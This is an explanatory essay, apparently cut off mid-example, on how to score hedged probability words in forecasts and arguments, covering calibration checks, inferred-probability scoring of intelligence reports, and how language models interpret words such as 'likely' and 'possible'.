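A scorer who doesn't assign numbers to words can still check whether claims given stronger words prove true more often. Suppose the same writer also called 10 claims "almost certain", of which 9 proved true, and 10 "possible", of which 3 proved true. The frequencies are 90%, 65% and 30%, which is the right order.

The scorer can also measure how well the words rank true claims above false ones. The writer's 25 true and 15 false claims make 375 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the stronger word in 217 pairs, the false claim has it in 37, and the words are the same in 121. Counting each tie as half gives 277.5 out of 375, or 0.74. Random labelling would average 0.5, and perfect sorting would give 1. The analysts Mandel and Barnes studied scored 0.94 on this measure, which uses only the order of the stated probabilities.

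These checks don't detect a writer who overstates everything. If the frequencies had been 60% for "almost certain", 40% for "likely" and 10% for "possible", the order would still be right and the ranking measure would be 0.70, almost as good as before. The checks also work only if the writer uses words of different strengths. In the original 20 claims every pair is a tie, so the measure is 0.5 regardless of the writer's skill. The scorer must also settle the order of the words in advance, which is awkward for "possible" because it has two readings.

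To catch overstatement, the scorer can ask whether the observed frequency falls outside every plausible range for the word. For "likely", take the range to be 60% to 85%. The observed 65% lies inside it, so the scorer cannot fault the writer. Sampling error makes the test weaker still. The standard error of a frequency of 65% in 20 independent claims is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} \approx 0.107$$

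or about 11 percentage points. If the writer meant 60% and was perfectly calibrated, 13 or more of the 20 claims would still prove true 42% of the time. If the writer meant 72%, 13 or fewer would prove true 32% of the time. Chance can easily account for both the slight underconfidence and the moderate overconfidence in the table. Only the 85% reading leaves a serious charge, because 13 or fewer true claims would then occur about 2% of the time.

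By the same standard of about 2%, the scorer could call the writer overconfident on every reading from 60% to 85% only if 7 or fewer of the 20 claims proved true. The scorer could suspect underconfidence on every reading only if all 20 proved true, though a calibrated writer who meant 85% would get that result 4% of the time. If the range is 50% to 95%, which covers the answers in Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz's survey, no result from 20 claims could show underconfidence on every reading, because a calibrated writer who meant 95% would get all 20 right more than a third of the time.

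Collecting more claims reduces the sampling error but doesn't narrow the range of meanings. With about 180 claims, a scorer could distinguish a frequency of 65% from 72% at the usual 95% level. With 2,000, the scorer would know the frequency to within about 2 points but still couldn't judge the calibration, because a frequency of 65% would make a writer who meant 72% overconfident and one who meant 60% underconfident.

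The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a similar caution about their bands, which show how far a calibrated forecaster's results can stray by chance. Claims in one argument often depend on the same source or assumption, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Twenty such claims may provide little more information than five independent ones.

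### Friedman and Zeckhauser's case for scoring

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argued in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence agencies should score their estimates even if analysts keep expressing probabilities in words. The agencies reviewed how analysts worked and held inquiries into famous failures, but kept no general record of accuracy. An analyst whose estimates were usually accurate could therefore suffer for one conspicuous mistake, and Congress could judge the agencies by events such as the Arab Spring, which hardly anyone had foreseen.

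Friedman and Zeckhauser considered the objection that a probabilistic estimate is never simply right or wrong. They accepted this for a single estimate, but replied that a large set of estimates separates skill from luck, just as a poker player who misjudges odds will lose over many hands.

Critics also said that intelligence questions are unique, so nobody can compare a stated probability with a frequency. Friedman and Zeckhauser replied that the score measures the analyst rather than the event. If the same question came up repeatedly, the agency could count past results and would need the analyst's judgment less.

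This reply is persuasive, but analysts are still hard to compare when some questions are harder than others. Someone who correctly gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will average a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who correctly gives a 1 in 13 chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace will average about 0.07. Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore compare only analysts who work on similar questions.

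They proposed three ways to handle the words. In one, an agency could fix a standard number for each word. For "likely" they suggested either 65%, the middle of its place on an official list of seven evenly spaced terms, or 69%, the average from Mosteller and Youtz's compilation. If 13 of a writer's 20 "likely" claims are true, the writer is perfectly calibrated at 65% and four points overconfident at 69%. That difference is well within sampling error for 20 claims, but it would not be in a very large record.

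Analysts could instead privately log the number they mean each time they write a probability word. This records what they meant in that sentence and prevents anyone from reinterpreting the word later. But readers never see the number, so an analyst who logs 60% and is right 60% of the time will get a good score even if the readers all understood 80%.

The remaining option is to leave the words untranslated and count how often the events described by each word occur. The counts show whether events described with words for higher probabilities occur more often, but judging whether 65% is the right frequency for "likely" requires translating the word into a number or at least a range. Friedman and Zeckhauser thought an agency could still assess both calibration and discrimination this way, but that claim is too strong for calibration.

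The counts would still be useful to readers. Lehner and colleagues imagine a policymaker who complains that the last report misled them and asks why anyone should trust the next one. An agency that had kept these counts could answer that events it gives a "very small chance" happen about 10% of the time. The policymaker could then interpret the phrase in this agency's reports without deciding what it ought to mean.

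### Judging a single argument without an outcome

Somebody who reads one article usually has no such record, and many conclusions never get a clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgments but did not score the 25% that explained something, such as the cause of an event, or the 15% that were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely".

Without outcomes, a grader can still ask whether a hedge fits the evidence, meaning whether a competent person who knew what the writer knew would assign the same probability. This differs from asking whether a writer's hedges fit the outcomes. Suppose a writer calls ten claims "very likely" because they all rest on a document that every available test shows to be genuine, and the document later turns out to be a forgery. The hedges fitted the evidence, though all ten claims may be false. Now suppose 70% of the claims in some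 field prove true, and a writer calls every claim in the field "likely" without reading anything. The hedges fit the outcomes, but the writer has ignored the evidence for and against each claim.

Lehner and colleagues accept this distinction for single cases. If a peace process succeeds after a report gave it "only a very small chance", they would have reviewers examine the reasoning, because calibration is of very little use in judging one forecast. But they don't trust such reviews to establish general lessons, because experts often misjudge how much their evidence supports. In one study they cite, doctors who were 80% certain that a patient had pneumonia were right only about 18% of the time. A grader can misjudge evidence just as badly. The grader's opinion deserves more weight if the grader has a good record on similar claims that could be resolved.

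The grader must also look at where the hedges are. Consider this argument: "The witness is likely to be telling the truth. If she is, the defendant was likely at the warehouse. So the defendant was likely at the warehouse." The first "likely" qualifies a premise, the second qualifies the inference from it, and the third qualifies the conclusion. If *A* is the premise and *C* the conclusion, then

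$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)$$

Suppose "likely" means 72%, and there is a 20% chance that the defendant was at the warehouse if the witness is lying. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.28, or about 57%. The writer hedged the premise and the inference at 72% and should have hedged the conclusion more heavily. If "likely" means the same number throughout, it is the right word for the conclusion only if the defendant was just as likely to be at the warehouse when the witness is lying, in which case her testimony would add nothing.

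Readers may overlook this loss of probability. Duan and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to average the probability words in a statement, so they would read two "likely"s together as still "likely".

Learning whether the conclusion is true would not show which hedge was wrong. If a camera recording proves that the defendant was elsewhere, the witness may have lied, or she may have told the truth about something that didn't place him at the warehouse. If she lied, the recording doesn't test the conditional claim, which was only about what follows if she was truthful.

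### Disagreements about the word and about the evidence

Two graders can agree about the witness and the warehouse and still disagree about the hedging. A grader who reads every "likely" as 85% calculates about 75% for the conclusion and may call it slightly overstated, while one who reads every "likely" as 60% calculates 44% and objects that the conclusion isn't likely.

Even when a conclusion has only one hedge, a grader's verdict depends on both the probability the grader infers from the hedge and the probability the grader thinks the evidence supports. The table shows four graders assessing the same "likely".

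| Grader | Reads "likely" as | Thinks the evidence supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 70% | overstated by 15 points |
| B | 60% | 70% | understated by 10 points |
| C | 70% | 55% | overstated by 15 points |
| D | 70% | 80% | understated by 10 points |

Graders A and B disagree only about what the probability word means, while C and D disagree only about the evidence. If they report only their verdicts, the two disputes look identical. More discussion of the evidence might bring C and D closer to agreement, but it would not settle the disagreement between A and B.

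To find out which kind of disagreement they have, an editor can collect the two numbers separately:

1. Delete the probability word from the conclusion and ask each grader how probable the conclusion is, given the evidence in the argument.
2. Restore the word and ask each grader what probability the writer meant by it.
3. Compare the graders' answers to each question.

Readers' own views may influence the probabilities they read into a report. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had five analysts give their own forecast on a question, then read an intelligence report and state the probability it conveyed. They concluded that the analysts had set their own views aside reasonably well. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disagreed, because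 the analysts' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they read into the reports.

That correlation alone does not prove that belief affected the analysts' reading. A well-informed reader's beliefs should often match a well-informed report, so some correlation would appear even if the analysts read perfectly. Better evidence comes from attaching the same word to different statements. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes work by Belem and colleagues in which language models assigned a higher number to a probability word when they rated the accompanying statement as true than when they rated it as false. People showed the same effect, but much smaller.

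An editor can test whether the word "likely" is causing graders to disagree by giving a new group the same argument with "70%" in its place. If the new group's verdicts are much closer together than the first group's, the word was causing most of the disagreement. If they are just as far apart, the graders are probably weighing the evidence differently, and the writer can't fix that by choosing a clearer hedge.

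## Having readers or language models infer the intended probability

An editor who asks readers what probability a writer meant can use the answers to score the writer, as well as to find out why graders disagree. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, turned this idea into a method for scoring political forecasts written in words. It has four steps:

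1. **Extract the claims.** A researcher lists the events that the document forecasts, keeping close to the original wording even when it is vague. The list leaves out forecasts that depend on some other event.
2. **Infer the probabilities.** Several readers receive the list and the whole document. They write down the probability that the document gives each event, whatever they think themselves, or leave the event blank if they can't tell. The researcher averages their answers.
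3. **Settle the outcomes.** Raters who have seen neither the document nor the readers' numbers look into each event and judge whether it happened. The researcher words the events so that the raters can't tell which way the document leaned.
4. **Score.** The researcher compares the averages with the outcomes, as if the writer had stated the averages.

The raters work blind because someone who knows that an intelligence agency called an event likely may be readier to conclude that it happened.

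### Six claims about Iraq

Lehner and colleagues illustrated the method with six claims from a January 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's stability. The claims covered the period to mid-2009. The error in the last column is the distance between the average inferred probability and the outcome.

| Claim | Readers' numbers | Average | Raters' verdicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | Yes, don't know | 0.12 |
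| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, blank | 83% | No, don't know | 0.83 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of stability | 80%, 85%, blank | 83% | Yes, don't know | 0.17 |
| Syria will provide a safe haven for Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Syria will do too little to stop foreign jihadists | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | Yes, yes | 0.15 |
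| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | Yes, no | none |

Only the two claims about outside actors came from a sentence with a probability word, "not likely". The passage on Syria described the present (it "continues to provide safe haven"), and the one on Turkey described an intention (it was "determined" to act). A scorer with a list of probability words and their meanings would have had nothing to look up for four of the six claims. Readers could still give numbers for those four, although their answers on Turkey ranged from 30% to 70%. The average of 50% suggests that the document implied even odds, but only one of the three readers interpreted it that way.

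Lehner and colleagues accepted a single rater's verdict unless the other rater contradicted it. The raters contradicted each other on the claim about Turkey, so it has no score. The five errors in the table average 0.28. Lehner and colleagues report an average of 0.33 for all six claims. Counting Turkey as an error of 0.50 gives a close figure, 0.32.

More than half of the total error comes from the claim about outside actors and violence. One rater decided that outside actors had been a "major driver" of the violence, and the other didn't know. If the first rater had applied a stricter standard for "major", the error on that claim would have been 0.17 and the average would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.15. Readers who are better at interpreting the hedge can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the wording of the event.

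### Results for 14 documents

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine forecasts by Stratfor (a company that sells geopolitical analysis), three by the military publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The documents contained forecasts of 237 events. Three readers with experience in intelligence analysis or national policy inferred probabilities for all 14 documents, and three more people read the two estimates.

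All three main readers gave a number for 201 events, and the intraclass correlation of their answers was 0.70. This means that roughly 70% of the variation in the numbers came from differences between the events rather than between the readers. The correlation would be 1 if the readers always gave the same number, and about 0 if their numbers had nothing to do with the event. For the two estimates, which had six readers, the correlation was 0.62.

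One reader's numbers averaged 71% and another's averaged 62%. The raters determined the outcomes of 187 events, of which 115, or about 61%, happened. If the events these two readers gave numbers for happened at the same rate, a scorer using the lower numbers would find the documents' average probability almost exactly right, while a scorer using the higher numbers would find the same documents about ten points too high.

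When the readers' answers were averaged, the documents' mean absolute error over the 187 events was 0.356, only moderately better than the 0.50 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The average inferred probability was 74% for events that happened and still 52% for events that did not.

Calibration looked much better. Lehner and colleagues grouped the events by inferred probability, rounded to the nearest 10%, and found an average gap of 0.11 between that probability and the share of events that happened. In the 90% group, for example, 41 of 51 events (80%) happened. They estimate that this gap was about 0.15 for the political experts in Philip Tetlock's long-running research, who had stated numerical probabilities themselves.

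The error was high mainly because of which forecasts the authors chose to publish. People who write short documents for policymakers seldom include near certainties, and they usually describe what they expect to happen rather than what they don't. As a result, 61% of the scored events had inferred probabilities between 70% and 90%.

Suppose a writer gives every claim 75% and exactly three quarters of the claims prove true. The calibration is perfect, but the mean absolute error is

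$$0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$$

which is worse than the documents' 0.356. Discrimination is zero because every claim has the same probability. Lehner and colleagues therefore considered the error and discrimination figures largely uninformative for documents whose authors pick their own topics. The calibration figure is more useful, but it applies only to the kind of forecast that these authors chose to publish.

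Absolute error also rewards overstatement. The writer in the example would expect an error of 0.375 after stating 75% but only 0.25 after claiming certainty. Lehner and colleagues used the measure because it is easy to understand, and did not claim that it encourages honest forecasts. Their calibration and discrimination figures imply a Brier score of about 0.19 (0.237 − 0.066 + 0.018). The analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied scored 0.074, but the two groups answered different questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to skill.

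### Errors by the raters and hindsight among the readers

When two raters both gave a verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time. Lehner and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single rater was right. If each rater is right with probability *q* and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.79$$

This gives a *q* of about 0.88. Random mistakes by the raters pull the observed frequencies towards 50%, so correcting for them raised the frequency at the 90% level from 80% to 84%. But across all levels, the correction barely changed the calibration.

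Assuming that raters make mistakes independently can make their agreement look like stronger evidence of accuracy than it is. Two raters who rely on the same news reports, or who misunderstand a vague phrase in the same way, can agree and both be wrong.

Hindsight could also have affected the readers, most of whom inferred the probabilities years after the events. A reader who remembers that something happened may find a stronger forecast of it in the text, which would make the document look more accurate. To test this, Lehner and colleagues had the readers infer probabilities for three of the Stratfor documents in 2011, near the start of the forecast period. If hindsight had raised the scores, the older Stratfor documents should have scored better than these three, but they had slightly worse calibration and much worse discrimination.

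The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the documents covered different years and events. Much of the better discrimination in 2011 came from one document on Sudan, which included 14 events that readers put at 7.5% on average and that did not happen. The older documents may have contained worse or harder forecasts, so hindsight could still have improved their scores.

### The dispute over readers' own beliefs

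Stastny and Lehner later used inferred probabilities to compare the forecasts in 41 US intelligence reports with those of a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. They posted 99 questions from the reports on the market, where participants used points to buy and sell shares in the possible answers. The price of a share served as the market's probability.

Most of the questions were narrower than the forecasts in the reports. In Stastny and Lehner's fictional example, a report warns of a greater risk of "widespread internal violence", and the question is whether clashes between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. A reader must interpret the report's hedge and estimate how likely the violence is to take that form.

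The market did better, with a mean absolute error of 0.302 compared with 0.416 for the inferred probabilities. The inferred probabilities were also far too high. Of 24 questions that readers put at around 70% on average, only eight came true. The narrower wording does not seem to explain this, because the error was much the same on the 28 questions that kept the vague language of the reports (0.427) as on the others (0.412). Stastny and Lehner had no firm explanation but suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

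Mandel doubted that the inferred probabilities reflected the reports at all. The five readers had first given their own forecasts on the same scale, so those numbers were fresh in their minds when they began the harder task of inferring one probability from a whole report. Mandel thought it implausible that they could ignore their own forecasts, since research has found that even judges struggle to disregard evidence they know is inadmissible.

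Mandel also compared Brier scores. The readers' own initial forecasts averaged 0.194, about as good as the market's 0.188, while the probabilities they inferred from the reports averaged 0.252. He concluded that Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with five analysts who did not take part in it. The five readers' Brier scores ranged from 0.145 for the best to 0.362 for the worst, so the apparent quality of the reports depended on who read them.

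If the readers had repeated their own forecasts, the two sets of numbers would have been equally accurate. Mandel attributes the difference to errors that readers added while trying to suppress their own views. But the reports' forecasts may also have been worse than the readers' own, in which case even a faithful reading would have scored worse. The Brier scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

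Mandel's main evidence for substitution was the correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they inferred. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that a person's own forecasts of Toronto's monthly temperatures would also correlate closely with forecasts they had copied from a weather website.

Lehner and Stastny therefore used the correlation between one reader's private forecasts and a different reader's inferences as a baseline. One reader's forecasts can't influence what another reader infers, so any correlation between them must come from the events themselves. This correlation averaged 0.26, while the correlation between a reader's own forecasts and inferences averaged 0.43. The squares of these figures differ by about 0.12, so Lehner and Stastny estimated, very roughly, that the readers'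 own beliefs accounted for 12% of the variance in what they inferred.

The baseline also matters when judging individual readers. One of the five had a correlation of 0.73 between their own forecasts and their inferences. Much of that probably reflects a view of events that the reader shared with the reports, rather than the reader substituting their own forecasts for the intended probabilities, because the same forecasts had a correlation of 0.63 with what another reader inferred. For another reader, the correlation between their own forecasts and inferences was only 0.15.

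Some readers clearly distinguished their own forecast from the probability they inferred from the report. One began with a forecast of 60%, inferred 75% from the report, and then lowered their own forecast to 25%.

The reply deals well with the correlation of 0.52, but not with Mandel's objection to the order of the questions. The 12% might have been smaller if the readers had inferred the report's probability before committing to their own. Stastny and Lehner could have measured this by randomizing the order.

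Lehner and Stastny also replied that a report may have no correct probability for readers to infer. A writer who uses "fair chance" may not have had a number in mind. Even if the writer did, Lehner and Stastny saw no reason to judge the report by something it left out. On this view, the score measures the report as its readers understood it, and bias in their reading can worsen the score.

Scoring the probabilities that readers infer is defensible, but a bad score doesn't show that the writer misjudged the evidence. The writer may have estimated the probabilities correctly but chosen a word that misled readers. An editor would need to correct the word choice in that case, but the reasoning if the writer was actually overconfident.

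Averaging also conceals claims that readers couldn't interpret. For 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, the inferred probabilities differed by at least 50 points. Stastny and Lehner wrote that widely varying inferences are evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast, but they scored these questions along with the rest.

### Language models reading single words

Experienced human readers are scarce, and more than half of Stastny and Lehner's questions had only one or two of them. A language model can read thousands of claims cheaply, and a scorer can repeat the reading exactly, but the readings are useful only if the model interprets probability words roughly as people do.

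Early language models did not reliably infer the intended probability. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave small models two versions of a sentence, one with a fitting probability word and one with a word at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 preferred the right version 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people chose it about 90% of the time. RoBERTa, another small model, improved from 53% to 84% after training on examples.

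Recent models come much closer to human readings of isolated words. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11 words with no surrounding sentence and asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, that an event described by each word would happen. The models' averages followed the same order as the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled, and were close to them for most words.

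The main exception was "possible", which has two readings and averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The instructions described 50 as a coin flip, which may have drawn the models towards that number. Petridis and colleagues did not try other wordings.

The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did to other words, including "unlikely" and "improbable". Human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, but the models' averages add up to about 96%, close to the 100% expected if the two words were exact opposites. A scorer who used a model to interpret human writing would tend to record probabilities that are slightly too high. For "possible", the recorded probability would be much too high if the writer meant what the average person means by the word.

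When Petridis and colleagues also asked for an explanation, most models gave more consistent answers across runs. But the models disagreed more with each other, and a few made serious errors. In one run, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing. Explanations are therefore useful mainly because they let a scorer catch errors like this one.

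### The round-trip test

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used its words consistently. They gave the model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model that phrase and asked for a number. If 43 becomes "about even" and "about even" becomes 50, the round-trip error is 7 points. They ran 150 trials per model.

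Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of numbers. If it returns only *k* evenly spaced values, each value covers a range of 100/*k* points. The average distance from the middle of such a range is a quarter of its width, so the smallest possible average error is 25/*k*. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

| Model | Different values returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
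|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all of them small, had errors above 25. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, although each family had only a few models to compare.

The test can rule out a model as a reader, but a model that passes may still misread people. A model that always described 90% as "likely" and always read "likely" as 90% would have no round-trip error, but it would misread most human writers, who use "likely" for lower probabilities.

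### Language models reading whole claims

In a real argument, the word is attached to a claim, and the model may have its own view of that claim, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 probability words and phrases into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model with what probability it thought "they" would launch first. GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from those in a survey of 123 people for 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" differed from the human median by 15 points.

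These differences don't show how well the models understood the words, because the models were asked for their own estimates. This makes little difference for an unnamed launch, but one of the longer sentences was about conspiracy theories suggesting that the moon landing was a hoax, with a probability word inserted before "a hoax". A model that understood "probably" should still answer that a hoax is very improbable. To infer the probability the writer intended, a scorer must ask what the writer thinks.

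Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, did ask about the speaker. They gave 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. The readers knew nothing about the boss's pets, so they could judge only from the probability word. The study covered 14 such expressions, and the researchers then put similar questions to ten language models.

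The score was how often an answer matched that of a randomly chosen person, on a scale with steps of five points. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%. Always giving the most common human answer would score 27.6%, the highest possible. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average individual.

The models scored well partly because their answers stayed close to the most common one and varied less than people's do. This makes them useful for estimating the usual reading of a word, but a poor guide to how much readers disagree. Several runs of a model may all return 70% for a word that people place anywhere from 50% to 95%.

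Belem and colleagues then replaced the unknowable statements with easy general-knowledge claims, half of them true and half false. For example, a speaker might think it "likely" that Lima is the capital of Peru, or that some other city is. The speaker uses the same word in both cases, so the inferred probability should be the same. People's agreement score fell by 0.9 points with these claims, while the models' fell by an average of 4.3. The six best models gave probabilities that averaged 7 points lower for false claims than for true ones. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points.

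The result held on 400 further science questions, where nine of the ten models had significant gaps of about 6 to 17 points. It also held when Belem and colleagues sampled answers from three OpenAI models instead of always taking the most probable answer.

This bias makes a writer look better than they are. Suppose a writer calls ten claims "likely" and seven of them prove true. A neutral reader who takes the word to mean 70% gives the writer a Brier score of 0.21. A model with access to the answers might assign the same word 73.5% in the true claims and 66.5% in the false ones, which improves the score to 0.18. That improvement comes from the model separating true claims from false ones, since the writer used the same word for all ten.

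The distortion can be large with "possible". Suppose five of ten "possible" claims are true. If a reader assigns 40% to all ten, the Brier score is 0.26. If a model infers 65% for the true claims and 15% for the false ones, the score is 0.07, which would be excellent for a human forecaster.

The risk is greatest when a scorer uses a model to assess old forecasts, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training, whereas a human reader might have forgotten them or never known them. Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models but removed the speaker and the claim, so their results can't show whether newer models' own knowledge still affects their readings. A scorer should test for this effect in the model they intend to use.

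### How many readers, and which ones

An average of several readers is more reliable than one reader's answer. If a single reader has a reliability of *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* similar readers is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Lehner and colleagues found a reliability of 0.70 for a single reader's estimates. At that level, averaging the estimates of three readers raises the reliability to about 0.88, and it rises to 0.92 with five readers and 0.96 with ten. Three to five readers are therefore enough for scoring a large collection of claims.

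Judging a single hedge takes more readers. If readers' answers for one claim have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average is about 7 points with three readers and about 4 with ten. An editor deciding whether one "likely" overstates the evidence by ten points would want at least ten readers.

Running one model ten times shows how much its answers vary at random, but any misreading built into the model appears in all ten runs, so they do not count as ten readers. Using several different models helps somewhat, although Petridis and colleagues found that the models shared a tendency to infer probabilities that were too high.

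The readers should resemble the writer's intended audience. Lehner and colleagues chose experienced professionals because they were the documents' serious readers, but recommended adding some readers who knew nothing about the subject. If the two groups infer similar probabilities, expert knowledge probably isn't distorting the reading. If their inferences differ, the experts may be substituting their own beliefs for the writer's, or they may understand conventions of the field that the others miss.

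Before using a model, a scorer should have people estimate the intended probabilities of a sample of claims from the same documents, perhaps 50, and compare the model's estimates with theirs. Checking agreement on isolated words is not enough, because four of the six claims about Iraq contained no probability word.

### With or without the surrounding text

Readers who see the whole document can interpret claims that have no probability word and can account for a qualification three paragraphs later. They also learn more about the subject, which makes their own opinions more likely to influence their estimates of the intended probability. Showing readers only the word avoids that influence, but their answers are then a small survey of what the word usually means.

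A scorer can use both methods by having one group read the original document and another read the hedged sentence with its subject replaced by something unknowable, as in the sentence about the boss's pets. If both groups infer about 70%, the probability word alone accounts for the estimate. If the first group infers 85% and the second still infers 70%, the document or the readers' own knowledge has raised the first group's estimate.

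A difference of this kind may reflect accurate reading, since "likely" can convey a higher probability in a document full of supporting evidence. The scorer needs a separate test to find out whether belief caused the difference.

### Detecting readers who substitute their own belief

The simplest way to test whether readers are reporting the writer's intended probability is to include a few claims with stated numbers. A reader who answers 40% when the text says "a 70% chance" is not reporting what the writer meant. A reader who passes this test may still fall back on personal opinion when the text is vague.

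Belem and colleagues' design is a stronger test. The scorer attaches the same probability word to claims the reader believes and claims the reader rejects, attributes them all to a named speaker, and compares the reader's average answers for the two groups. A gap of two or three points would hardly affect a calibration score. If the gap is 20 points, the scorer should find another reader or, if the reader is a model, ask more explicitly for the speaker's opinion and repeat the test.

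For claims from a real document, the scorer can also collect the readers' own forecasts and use Lehner and Stastny's baseline, which is that each reader's inferences should correlate about as closely with other people's forecasts as with the reader's own. This comparison needs a fair number of claims that several readers have all judged, since correlations based on 20 or 30 claims are very uncertain.

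The order of the questions can affect the answers. Readers' own forecasts may influence what they infer if they state them first, as Mandel argued, but if they state them afterwards, the document may already have changed their minds. Readers had revised their own forecast towards what they inferred from the report in 153 of the 190 cases where Stastny and Lehner could compare the directions of the two. The scorer can measure both effects by assigning the order at random. With a model, the scorer can ask the two questions in separate conversations, so that the model sees neither answer when giving the other.

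### What to report alongside the score

A score based on inferred probabilities means little unless the scorer says who the readers were, how many there were and what they saw. If the reader is a model, the scorer needs to give its exact version and the wording of the question. The scorer should also report how many claims the raters could not settle and how often they agreed. Lehner and colleagues' scores cover 187 of 237 events, and the other 50 may well have been the vaguest.

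The scorer should handle claims separately when readers infer very different probabilities from them, because the average may not match any reader's interpretation. The scorer can set a limit in advance, such as a spread of 50 percentage points, and report the share of claims that exceed it as a fault in the writing. The scorer should then calculate the score both with and without those claims, so that a writer can't improve it by writing ambiguously.

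The scorer should also calculate the score separately for each reader. If the scorer publishes only the average, nobody can see whether the verdict depends on the choice of reader.

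## Scoring a word as a distribution of probabilities

Averaging readers' answers hides how much they disagree. A scorer can keep that information by translating a probability word into a distribution, a curve showing how readers' interpretations of it spread between 0 and 100%. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a calibration score on such curves in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*. They argue that no single number or range can represent this spread. They use a survey of 142 radiologists in which 17.6% took "possibly" to mean 10% to 25%, and 16.9% took it to mean 25% to 75%.

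Wang and colleagues give each word a beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1 shaped by two parameters, *a* and *b*. The mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as *a* + *b* grows. They choose *a* and *b* to match the mean and variance of the survey answers. The area under the curve is 1, unlike the area under a membership function, so the area over any range is the share of readings that fall there.

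### Dividing a claim among bins

The usual expected calibration error puts each claim into one bin of similar probabilities. Wang and colleagues divide the claim among the bins. If 30% of a word's curve lies between 60% and 70%, then 0.3 of every claim with that word goes into that bin. Let $w_{ib}$ be the share of claim *i* that goes into bin *b*, $m_{ib}$ the average reading of its word within that bin, and $o_i$ the outcome. The size of the bin, its observed frequency and its average stated probability are then

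$$\hat p_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_{ib} \qquad \hat o_b = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\,o_i}{\sum_i w_{ib}} \qquad \hat f_b = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\,m_{ib}}{\sum_i w_{ib}}$$

and the calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \hat p_b\,\left|\hat o_b - \hat f_b\right|$$

If every word stands for a single number, this is the ordinary calibration error.

Two bins, below 50% and 50% or above, are enough for an example worked by hand. Let "maybe" be Beta(2,2), which Wang and colleagues also use as an illustration. Its density is 6*x*(1 − *x*) and its mean is 50%. Let "likely" be Beta(3,1), with density 3*x*² and a mean of 75%. This mean is closer to the average reading of 72% in the health studies than the 80% mean of Beta(4,1), which Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) used for "likely" in a conference poster also titled *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*.

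| Word | Share below 50% | Average reading there | Share at 50% or above | Average reading there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| Likely | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.804 |

Suppose a writer calls eight claims "maybe" and four are true, and calls eight others "likely" and six are true. Each frequency matches the mean of that word's distribution.

1. The lower bin receives 8 × 0.5 = 4 claims' worth of "maybe" and 8 × 0.125 = 1 of "likely", or 5 in all. The upper bin receives 4 + 7 = 11.
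2. The true claims contribute 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.125 = 2.75 to the lower bin, so its observed frequency is 2.75/5 = 0.55. The upper bin has 7.25/11 = 0.659.
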